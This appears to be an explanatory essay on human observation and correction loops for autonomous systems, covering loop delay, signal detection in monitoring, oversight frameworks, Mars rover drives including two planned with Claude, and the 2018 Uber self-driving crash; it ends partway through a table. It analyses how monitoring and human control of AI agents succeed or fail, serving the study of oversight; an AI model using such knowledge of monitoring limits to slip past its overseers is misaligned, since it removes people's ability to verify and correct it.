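# Human observation and correction loops for verifying what autonomous systems do

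## How a human correction loop works and what it can verify

A correction loop is a cycle in which a system acts, an observer reports the outcome, an operator corrects the system, and the observer checks the next outcome. The observer may be a person or an instrument. The operator is the person or organisation that can stop, override or change the system or undo its actions, and is often someone other than the observer. People use these loops to supervise machines that work for long stretches without step-by-step instructions. Mars rovers, airliners, stock-trading programs and driverless cars all depend on them, as do AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by using tools such as a command line or a browser.

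Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fields now regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. It also warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Much depends on whether the loop can verify the system's actions, which means gathering enough evidence to accept or reject the claim that an action did what someone intended.

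### One turn of the loop

A homeowner has set an electronic timer to run her garden sprinkler on the front lawn for 40 minutes at five in the morning, while she is asleep. At five the timer opens the valve (the system acts). At seven a neighbour sees water running across the pavement (he observes the outcome). He tells her at six that evening (he reports). She wonders whether a pipe has split or the watering lasts too long, and concludes that it lasts too long (she decides). By half past six she has cut the time to 20 minutes (she corrects). The next morning one of them looks at the pavement again.

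People often skip the last step, which is to check the pavement the next day. Without that check, the owner knows only that she pressed some buttons and that the display shows a new setting. She doesn't know whether the change worked, and she may have shortened the watering of the back garden by mistake.

The loop delay is the time from an action to an effective correction, including the time to detect, report, decide and act. Here it is about thirteen hours, eleven of which passed between the neighbour's walk and the evening conversation. The delay does little harm because the timer runs once a day and the owner resets it before the next run. If the water had been running into a cellar full of cardboard boxes, they would have been ruined before the neighbour got up. The point of no return, the moment after which nobody can prevent an action's harm, would have come at around half past five.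 Delay can also lead to overcorrection, since an owner who cuts the watering time again before seeing the effect of the first cut may end up with a parched lawn.

### Approval and veto

Suppose the same sprinkler's timer instead sends a message to its owner's phone at five and opens the valve only when she taps "yes". She is then a human in the loop, meaning the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. If the valve opens at five unless she taps "no", she is a human on the loop, meaning the system acts unless a person watching it intervenes.

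Requiring approval prevents a machine from doing harm before a person has decided whether it should act, but the machine has to wait for that person. If it waters a lawn, for example, the lawn dries out when the owner oversleeps. A veto lets the machine work at its own pace, but silence counts as consent, so the record is the same whether the owner checked the garden or was asleep.

Writers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. In *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (Carnegie Council, 2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen use "in the loop" for a person who can halt a system, and they accuse policymakers of adopting "on the loop" to move people further from the machinery. Their example of a good overseer is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet air-defence officer who in 1983 judged that an alarm of nuclear attack was a malfunction. They write that Petrov had 30 minutes, whereas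 today's automated systems make decisions in milliseconds.

That comparison confuses the time available for a decision, which was 30 minutes for Petrov, with the time a machine needs to compute, which is milliseconds. If a program takes a millisecond to refuse next month's benefit payment, people still have a month to review the refusal. Fast computation rules out human review only when the decision takes effect immediately. The essay's argument is stronger for remote supervision, where network lag, slow human thinking and missing information all add to the loop delay.

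A decision can be in effect automatic even when a person approves it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that this happens when the person accepts an output mainly because the system produced it. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort people by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the algorithm.

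Frequent agreement proves little by itself, since officers would also often agree with a very good tool. Cases where the tool is wrong are more informative. The European Union paper describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. An approver who sees the machine's answer first therefore provides poor independent evidence of whether that answer is right.

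### Outcomes and the actions that produced them

A damp lawn at seven in the morning is evidence that the sprinkler ran, but rain would also leave it damp. A neighbour who reports a wet lawn has checked the outcome, but someone would have to read the water meter or the valve's log to check the action. The two checks can disagree. Rain can wet the lawn when the valve never opened, and a split pipe can leave it dry even though the timer and the valve both worked.

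An action can also achieve its purpose while causing damage elsewhere. If the sprinkler keeps the lawn green but soaks the cellar wall, the owner has a silent defect, which is an error that passes the available checks because the visible result looks right. Inspecting the grass more often won't help, because the grass doesn't show whether the wall is wet.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, draw the same distinction for AI agents. They point out that matching an agent's tool call to the one specified in a test doesn't show that anyone had authorised the action or that the desired result followed. They count an agent's work as verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own report can establish success, compliance with policy and the important side effects. Asking the same model whether it succeeded doesn't qualify. In their view, a narrow coding agent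 may be easier to verify than a stronger general model that clicks through an online account, because the coding agent leaves automated tests and a record of every changed line.

Zhu and Cai also conclude that agents' means of acting have grown more convincingly than the evidence for checking what they do. They base this on selected representative systems and don't claim to measure the whole field, so the conclusion is weaker than their underlying distinction between the means of acting and the evidence for checking.

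Repeated success shows less than it seems to. Suppose the pavement stays dry for 30 mornings in a row. A fault that occurs at random on one morning in ten would have a 4% chance of not appearing in that time (0.9^30). So 30 good outcomes rule out a failure rate above one in ten with roughly 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 good outcomes. Both calculations assume that conditions are similar each morning, so dry pavement throughout spring is weak evidence that it will stay dry in the first hard frost.

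### Wiener and Samuel on the speed of criticism

Evidence can also arrive too late. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave the classic treatment of this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was answering people who assumed that humans can always interfere with a machine they have built.

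He granted that people can probably understand any machine they make eventually, but objected that they may not do so until after the machine has finished. On a limited range of tasks, machines act far faster than people, so human criticism may have no effect until "long after it is relevant". For example, a car may hit a wall before the driver can react to what he sees and stop it.

Wiener then distinguished the power to act from the knowledge of when to act. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch can be unaware that the machine needs stopping. Finding the right remedy also takes time. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom fetch water and nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed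 to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener's most useful example is a factory programmed for maximum output, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Bottle-making is slow by electronic standards, but the bottles still pile up faster than the owner finds out that he can't sell them. Wiener wrote that this problem arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, regardless of which is faster. He concluded that when people can't intervene in time, they had better be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

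Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist known for his checkers-playing program, published a reply in *Science* that September. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from them under rules the programmer specified. He also said that, except when it malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* retains his criticism of Wiener in that last statement, the phrase "Wiener to the contrary".

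Wiener and Samuel disagreed about originality. Wiener pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and he took this as proof that learning machines escape their makers' fully effective control. But even if Samuel was right about where intentions come from, the bottle factory would still go bankrupt, because it makes every bottle on the owner's instruction and he hears about the result too late. That part of the argument doesn't depend on the machine having a will.

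Samuel (1981) held to his view in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, calling the later fears "largely unjustified" and complaining about people who blamed the computer for human failings. In the same drafts, he wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain. Two decades in which computers did a great deal of good are fair evidence against general pessimism, but weak evidence about any particular system whose errors spread faster than its operator can learn of them.

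### Loop delay against the point of no return

Wiener wrote no formula, but his argument comes down to some short arithmetic. Call the loop delay *D* and the time from an action to its point of no return *T*. The loop can prevent the harm only if

*D* < *T*.

This is a minimum requirement, since a correction can arrive early and still be wrong. When *D* is longer than *T*, the harm from the first action is done, and the operator can only limit repetition. If the system repeats the same error *r* times per minute and each error does harm *h*, the harm before correction is roughly

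*H* ≈ *r* × *h* × *D*.

The estimate assumes that errors come at a steady rate, each does the same damage, and the damage is immediate. If the operator can still reverse each action within a grace period *T*, the most recent errors are recoverable and the harm falls to *r* × *h* × (*D* − *T*). The harm reaches zero when the loop delay *D* shrinks to *T*, which is the same as the prevention condition.

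Suppose two billing programs have the same fault and wrongly charge customers $1 at a time. One does this once a minute and the other 1,000 times a second. The same staff watch both programs and take ten minutes to stop either one: four to notice the fault, one to report it, three to decide what to do and two to switch the program off. In that time, the slow program wrongly charges customers a total of $10 and the fast one $600,000.

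| Loop delay | Errors at one a minute | Errors at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | 60,000 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 600,000 |
| 1 day | 1,440 | 86.4 million |

The staff would have to notice, report, decide and act within a hundredth of a second to hold the fast program to ten errors, and better training won't make them that fast. The company can give people time to decide by slowing the program down, capping the size of a charge, or installing a circuit breaker, an automatic rule that halts a system when a measurement crosses a set limit.

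It can also lengthen *T*. If every charge sits in a queue for 15 minutes before it takes effect, a ten-minute loop is quick enough at either speed, provided the staff can cancel the whole queue at once. If a clerk has to reverse each charge by hand, taking ten seconds each time, the slow program's ten errors take less than two minutes to correct, while the fast program's 600,000 take 69 days of continuous work. Correction time then grows with the number of errors, so a loop delay measured when there are few errors will greatly underestimate the delay when there are many.

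### Monitoring as signal detection

Detection is usually the hardest part of the delay to pin down. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, an idea from the psychology of perception. The overseer collects cues, such as an odd output or a broken rule, until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. The standard theory sorts the resulting judgements into four kinds:

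| | The overseer raises an alarm | The overseer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| The action was faulty | Hit | Miss |
| The action was sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

An overseer's threshold is the amount of evidence she requires before raising an alarm. If she lowers it, she catches more faults but also interrupts more sound actions, and raising it has the opposite effect. To reduce both misses and false alarms, she needs better cues or more skill in reading them.

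The trade-off between missed faults and false alarms is harder when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are faulty, and a fairly accurate overseer catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the sound actions. She raises about 500 false alarms along with the 9 real ones, so fewer than 2% of her alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than 42 hours and finds nine faults. That workload makes it tempting to raise the threshold for flagging an action, and long watches for rare events also wear down attention.

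People also shift their thresholds for reasons unrelated to the evidence. According to the European Union paper, operators may decline to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under those conditions, a low number of overrides would reveal very little about the algorithm's accuracy.

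A higher threshold for halting lengthens the loop delay, because an overseer who waits for one more cue will be right more often but will act later. In the billing example, each extra minute of waiting costs customers $1 with the slow program and $60,000 with the fast one. A fast system therefore justifies halting on weaker evidence, as long as an unnecessary halt does little harm.

### Six conditions for a working loop

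A loop can verify and correct an action only if six conditions hold. The sprinkler can fail each one separately, and most have some counterpart in Gaube and colleagues' oversight framework.

| Condition | How the sprinkler loop can fail it | Nearest element in Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is visible | Water seeps into a cellar that nobody enters | Availability of information |
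| The observer can trace the outcome to the action | The lawn is wet, but it rained overnight | Clear mappings from distant cues to the point of failure |
| The report is accurate | The neighbour names the wrong lawn | Detection and interpretation of cues |
| The correction arrives in time | The owner hears at six in the evening about water that ruined the boxes before six in the morning | Latency between a cue and the failure |
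| The operator has an effective correction | The owner has lost the code that unlocks the timer | Capability of the overseer, feasibility of the intervention |
| Someone checks the correction | The owner resets the wrong part of the garden and never looks again | Return to monitoring after an intervention |

The correction loop works only when all six conditions hold, so moderate reliability in each gives poor reliability overall. If each condition holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six hold at once only about 74% of the time.

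Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a control loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They say monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the overseer can detect it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer is able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and that a suitable action is feasible in the circumstances. These conditions for intervention build on 2024 work by Sterz and co-authors, whom Gaube and colleagues also credit with the requirement that an overseer understand when action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. The European Union paper takes its definition of oversight from the same work, in which a person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene.

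People often understand an automated system but have no power to change what it does. In 2020 the English exam regulator Ofqual standardised school grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the European Union paper, the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Oversight can also fail when people have a control but it achieves little, so Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

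The sixth condition has the least support in the published frameworks. The cycle that Gaube and colleagues draw returns to monitoring after an intervention, but none of their five preconditions requires anyone to confirm that the intervention worked. An owner can have good information, full authority and a feasible remedy and still reset the wrong part of her garden.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, which is possible only if the loop delay is shorter than the time to the point of no return. Systemic oversight uses records gathered over days or weeks to guide retraining or redesign, so it limits repeated harm. The third layer enforces legal and contractual duties. An organisation can do systemic oversight well and still have no way to protect the first person harmed. The European Union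 paper therefore concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

Gaube and colleagues have not yet measured whether their framework works. They developed it at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and tried it on paper in four fields: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise usefully exposed a risk that responsibility would blur between two designated overseers. But they define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, and the four exercises did not measure harm. They also concede that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting AI models, which might need guardrails fixed before deployment, much as Wiener asked of any machine too fast to interrupt.

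## Mars rovers and correction across a delay of minutes

Perseverance, a car-sized rover, has been exploring Jezero crater on Mars since February 2021. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California runs it for NASA. Its operators can't steer it live with a joystick, because a picture takes minutes to arrive from Mars and a command takes just as long to go back. They see what the rover did only afterward, but they can still verify most of its drives.

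Radio signals travel at the speed of light, about 18 million kilometres a minute. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) puts the average distance to Mars at 225 million kilometres. Anthropic, whose AI model planned two drives in December 2025, gives 362 million in *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. The nearest and farthest distances below are the rough extremes of the two planets' orbits.

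| Distance to Mars | Signal one way | Signal there and back |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, about 55 million km | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Average, 225 million km | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| December 2025 drives, 362 million km | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Farthest, about 400 million km | 22 minutes | 44 minutes |

### One planning cycle

A cycle begins when data from the last drive arrive, mostly through spacecraft orbiting Mars. The data include pictures and readings from the rover's motors, wheels and tilt sensors. The team compares where the rover stopped with where it should have stopped, and looks for signs of trouble along the way, such as a wheel that slipped.

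The rover's drivers then plan the next route by marking waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. JPL says these are usually no more than 100 metres apart. The drivers run the commands through a simulator, then transmit them through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas.

From then on the rover drives itself. Its AutoNav software builds a map of the ground from camera images, compares possible paths and steers around obstacles between waypoints. Anthropic notes that AutoNav has only the rover's own viewpoint and can't plan far ahead, which is why people lay out the longer route. The drivers also set limits on readings such as tilt and wheel slip. If a reading crosses its limit, or the software finds no safe path, an automatic circuit breaker stops the rover without a signal from Earth, and the rover waits for new instructions.

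Signal travel time accounts for little of the loop delay. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes, and the team typically sends at most one driving plan per sol. Even in December 2025, when Mars was far from Earth, the 40 minutes of signal time made up less than 3% of a one-sol cycle. The rest of the cycle is spent on analysis, planning, and waiting for an orbiter to pass overhead and for the Martian morning.

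But 40 minutes is far too long for an emergency stop. JPL reports that Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December 2025, an average of 1.6 metres a minute. At that pace it would reach a rock ten metres ahead in about six minutes. If it sent a picture of the rock to Earth and someone replied at once with an order to stop, the order would arrive after the rover had driven 66 metres. The hazard checks therefore have to run on the rover, where the delay is short enough for it to stop in time.

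### Why delayed steering overshoots

Suppose a driver on Earth tries to steer continuously anyway. She wants the rover to follow a straight line, and *x* is its distance from that line in metres. She commands a sideways speed in proportion to the error on her screen. If her picture and her command together take a time *τ* to make the round trip, the error changes according to

d*x*/d*t* = −*K* · *x*(*t* − *τ*).

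The minus sign means that she steers back towards the line. *K* is how strongly she corrects. At *K* = 0.1 per minute, she steers fast enough to remove a tenth of the displayed error each minute. But the displayed error is *τ* minutes out of date. The rover may have already crossed the line while her screen still shows it on the far side, so she keeps steering it the wrong way.

Whether the error dies out depends on the product of the two quantities. The loop is stable only if

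0 < *Kτ* < π/2, or about 1.57.

At the limit, the rover swings from side to side forever, by the same amount each time. Let the error be cos(*ωt*), where *ω* sets how fast the rover swings. The error's rate of change, −*ω* sin(*ωt*), must equal the driver's delayed command, −*K* cos(*ωt* − *ωτ*). The two have the same shape when the delay is a quarter of a complete swing, so that *ωτ* = π/2. They are then equal if *ω* = *K*, which gives *Kτ* = π/2. The swings shrink if *Kτ* is below this value and grow if it is above.

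To keep the loop stable with a 40-minute round trip, the driver has to keep *K* below 0.039 per minute, which means correcting less than 4% of the displayed error each minute. To avoid any overshoot, she has to keep *Kτ* at or below 1/*e* (about 0.37), which limits her to less than 1% a minute. At that limit, about a third of a steady error already on her screen would remain after 80 minutes, when the rover had driven another 130 metres. Corrections this small are too slow to steer the rover round a rock.

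We can show the same thing without calculus by treating time as a series of discrete steps. The rover starts 10 metres off its intended path, and at each step the driver sees where it was one step earlier. The new error is the current error minus the driver's correction.

| Step | Correct all of the error seen | Correct half of the error seen | Correct all of it, then wait for a fresh picture |
|---|---|---|---|
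| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, the driver puts the rover on its line at step 2. But her next picture is from step 1 and still shows an error of 10 metres, so she corrects it again and sends the rover 10 metres too far the other way. The pattern 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0 repeats without end. If she corrected 120% of the error she saw, the swings would grow. If she corrected half, the error would shrink to zero after some overshooting.

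In the last column, the driver makes the same full correction as in the second. She succeeds because she acts only on pictures taken after her last correction took effect.

The equation is a simplification, since people can anticipate and can remember what they have just done, but it captures a real limit on them. *Performance constraints and compensation for teleoperation with delay* describes delay as a limit on bandwidth, meaning how quickly a target can change before the operator can no longer follow it, and supports the calculation with a tracking experiment using a human operator.

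### Move and wait

In the early 1960s, when remote work on the Moon and the sea floor was becoming a practical question, engineers at MIT studied how people cope with such delays. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed people using a remote hand that moved in two directions to grasp a small block, with delays of 0, 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds.

Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reported that most of the operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy. They made a movement without feedback, waited for the picture to catch up, and then made the next one. The driver in the last column of the table does the same.

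It also made the cost of delay predictable. In its simplest form, the relation is

time with delay ≈ time without delay + *N* × (delay + reaction time),

where *N* is the number of times the operator stops to look. Ferrell could predict how long a task would take from measurements made with no delay at all. That would be impossible if delay made people clumsier in some erratic way. Under move and wait, the delay mostly adds pauses.

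In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1966) watched people arrive at the strategy. Operators used knobs and switches to move a pair of simulated fingers on a computer screen, pick up a block and lower it into a hole. Three people, including McCandlish, each completed ten runs under 18 combinations of delay, sluggishness and type of display. He told them to use as few commands as they could and not to hurry.

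In their first several runs, the operators tended to work the controls continuously, trying to steer. After some experience with a noticeable delay, they switched to a move-and-wait strategy. Two refused to believe that the shortest delay, 0.27 seconds, existed. The averages below are for the most sluggish load with a continuous view.

| Delay | Time to finish | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86 seconds | 16.4 |
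| 0.27 seconds | 90 seconds | 17.2 |
| 3.2 seconds | 117 seconds | 18.1 |

The longest delay increased the time by more than a third but added fewer than two commands. If a reaction takes 0.2 seconds, the extra 31 seconds amount to about nine waits. At Mars's distance in December 2025, nine waits for a signal would take six hours. The strategy would still work there, but it would be impractically slow for stacking blocks.

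McCandlish also saw an inexperienced visitor, who hadn't yet learned to wait, try to manoeuvre the most sluggish load with a 3.2-second delay, and the motion became unstable. The equation predicts this runaway swing, because the load's own slowness adds to the lag, but one episode isn't much of a test.

He also tested whether operators needed moving pictures, which matters for rovers because their teams work largely from stills. About every four seconds, the display showed either a moving view or a frozen snapshot for 0.6 seconds. With a 3.2-second delay, an experienced operator took 127 seconds with the moving view and 128 with the snapshots. A beginner took 140 and 176 seconds, but he did all the snapshot runs first, so some of the difference may be due to practice.

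A test with three operators and a flat cartoon of a block is weak evidence for a general claim. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tried the idea on a real mechanical arm with six directions of movement, comparable to a human arm and hand. He created a 3.5-second delay by running one video tape through two recorders. The first recorded the picture, and the second played it back 26 inches further along the tape. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and fitted a plate over a peg, doing each task at an easy and a harder size.

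The move-and-wait strategy worked again, and completion time rose linearly with the number of waits. Black found that delay most impaired the parts of a task that needed precision. An operator needs more looks to get a peg into a hole than to carry it across a table. For a rover team, this favours commanding long, coarse movements and leaving fine adjustments to whatever system can see the ground without delay.

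McCandlish had also tried that division of labour. He gave his operators three automatic routines, for picking up the block, finding the hole and setting the block down, each guided by simulated touch sensors at the remote end. The operator acted as a supervisor, choosing a routine and letting it run. He concluded that this had some advantages when the task was hard to control directly. Similarly, AutoNav steers Perseverance around rocks while people choose the destination.

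All of this assumes that the task can pause while the operator waits. *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a 2014 paper on remote surgery, tested people guiding a robot arm along a path with and without time pressure. When people could take their time, they began to move and pause at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but made them slower. With a set pace and a 90-second limit, accuracy tended to fall substantially beyond the same 1.5-second delay, and some people failed to finish.

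### Seven minutes to the ground

Controllers cannot choose the pace of a Mars landing. On 18 February 2021, Perseverance went from the top of the atmosphere to the surface in about seven minutes, while a signal to Earth took a little over eleven. By the time controllers learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes.

An order in reply would have taken another eleven minutes. The loop delay was therefore at least 22 minutes, even if the controllers responded immediately, and the point of no return was at most seven minutes away. A rover on the ground can usually stop safely and wait for instructions, but the spacecraft could not pause its descent.

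The engineers had to verify the system before the landing. They simulated descents and tested the hardware on Earth, and NASA launched three sounding rockets from Virginia in 2017 and 2018 to open parachutes at supersonic speed. They also had experience from Curiosity, an earlier rover that landed in 2012 by the same method, in which a rocket-powered stage lowers the rover to the ground on cables.

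Norbert Wiener had asked this of anyone who starts a machine they can't interrupt. A successful parachute test is also a different kind of evidence from a report on a finished drive. It shows that the design can work under the test conditions, but not that the parachute will open in the wind on landing day. If it failed to open, nobody on Earth could find out in time to help.

The spacecraft made the quick corrections on board. As it came down, its software matched camera images of the ground with a stored map and steered towards a safe spot. People had chosen the map, marked the hazards and tested the program, but they took no part in its decisions during the descent. The data that reached Earth afterwards could improve only later landings.

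### Two drives planned with Claude

For 28 years, people planned the routes of NASA's Mars rovers. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove routes that an AI model had planned, the first two such drives on another planet. JPL's engineers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run programs.

The model did part of the rover drivers' planning on Earth, before anyone sent a command. The engineers first gave it data and experience from their years of driving. It then analysed photographs taken from orbit by the high-resolution HiRISE camera and maps of the ground's slope. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints.

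According to Anthropic, the model built the path out of ten-metre segments, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers created for an earlier pair of rovers. The self-criticism may have improved the plan, but it was not an independent check because the model used the same pictures both times.

Before transmission, the engineers also ran the commands through JPL's "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL says this was to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation predicted the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards.

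The drivers also reviewed the plan themselves, and Anthropic says they made only minor changes. In its example, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Pictures from the rover's cameras, which the model had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the view from orbit did, and the drivers divided that stretch of the route more precisely.

The correction was small, but the drivers made it because they had evidence that the model lacked. A simulator can test a route only against the terrain in its map, so it won't find a ripple that the map leaves out, however many variables it tracks.

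JPL and Anthropic describe the human role differently. A caption in JPL's release says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", and the release says that the model used the same imagery and data as those planners do. Anthropic's account says that drivers changed the route because of images the model did not have. Anthropic's account is more specific and less flattering to its own product, which is a reason to believe it on this point.

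| | 8 December 2025 | 10 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Martian day of the mission | Sol 1,707 | Sol 1,709 |
| Distance driven | 210 metres | 246 metres |

The total is 456 metres, which Anthropic rounds down to about 400. JPL also published a map of the second drive with the planned and actual routes in different colours, so people can compare what the rover did with what it was told to do. The map is better evidence than the distance alone, because a rover can cover 246 metres and end up in the wrong place.

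Both drives succeeded, but two successes show very little about reliability. By the same calculation as for the dry pavements, they rule out only failure rates above 78%, with 95% confidence. The drives also tested the model together with its reviewers and the simulator. To find out how good the model is by itself, JPL would need to compare many of its unedited routes with human-planned routes over the same ground. It could do most of that in simulation, without risking a rover.

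The engineers estimate that the method will halve route-planning time, according to Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the figure. This would free people for other work, but it wouldn't necessarily shorten the loop delay, because a plan finished sooner may still have to wait for the next Martian morning.

How the drivers use the time matters more for verification. Vandi Verma, a roboticist on the Perseverance team, says in the JPL release that she expects AI tools to help rovers handle drives of a kilometre or more while keeping the operators' workload low. At the pace of 10 December, a kilometre would take about ten hours. If the team reviews the results once per drive, the rover will cover four times as much ground between reviews as it did that day, and its onboard stops will have to catch more of the problems.

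### Why the rover can afford the delay

Perseverance can tolerate a day's delay that would be unacceptable in a car, mainly because the rover can wait. When its software finds no safe path, it can stand still overnight, though some science is lost. This gives operators hours or days longer to correct most driving problems before it is too late, provided that the rover stops before it gets into trouble.

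The rover also does very little. It follows one driving plan a day, so a fault in the planning can spoil about one drive before people see the result. The team can examine each drive individually and has time to spend hours on a few hundred metres.

The rover sends back pictures, wheel readings and a record of its position, which let the team trace a bad outcome to its cause. If the rover stops short, they can usually tell whether the motors failed, the wheels slipped or the software rejected a path. A single message reading "drive complete" would arrive just as quickly but be far less useful for working out what happened.

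Good evidence of a problem doesn't guarantee that operators can fix it. In 2009 an older rover, Spirit, broke through into soft soil. Its operators knew it was stuck and had as long as they liked to rehearse ways of getting it out, but they had no command that would free it. NASA eventually gave up trying, according to R&D World, a trade publication.

The harm from Curiosity's drives was hard to see because the rover kept reaching its destinations while its wheels wore out. The wheels are aluminium, with a skin less than a millimetre thick between the treads. Engineers had expected dents and some holes, but towards the end of 2013, more than a year after the landing, they saw that the damage was growing much faster than they had planned for. Sharp rocks fixed in the ground were punching through the metal.

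This defect was silent, and a shorter signal delay would not have revealed it. The team had to inspect the rover as well as the route, so it began photographing the wheels at regular intervals with the camera on the rover's arm. It also chose gentler ground where it could. In 2017 it sent new software that adjusts the speed of each wheel as it climbs over a rock, which reduces the force on the others. These measures could not repair the holes, but Curiosity was still driving in 2026.

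## The 2018 Uber crash and the limits of watching for rare failures

A rover can stand still overnight while people work out what went wrong, but the supervisor of a car travelling at 45 mph has only a few seconds to react. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The Uber employee in the driver's seat was a human on the loop, meaning that the software drove unless she intervened. Under Uber's procedures, she was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

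The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and from video of the road and the operator.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 44 mph | Nothing yet | Looked down towards her phone |
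| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and labelled her a vehicle, not in the SUV's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Relabelled her an unknown object, standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Relabelled her a vehicle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Predicted that the "vehicle" would drive along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
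| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Relabelled her a bicycle, standing still | Still looking down |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Relabelled her an unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Relabelled her a bicycle in the SUV's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second suppression of braking | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
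| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, about 107 metres ahead, and tracked her until the collision, but the software failed to interpret their data correctly. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions. Without them, it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software therefore processed a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, and did not predict that any of them would enter the SUV's lane until just before the collision.

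Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car didn't signal to her that the delay had begun. If braking within the software's limits still couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the system was designed to issue an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

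### Where the time went

The 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact break down as follows.

| Stage | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising that Herzberg was in the SUV's path | 4.4 seconds | 79% |
| Suppressing the brakes | 1.0 second | 18% |
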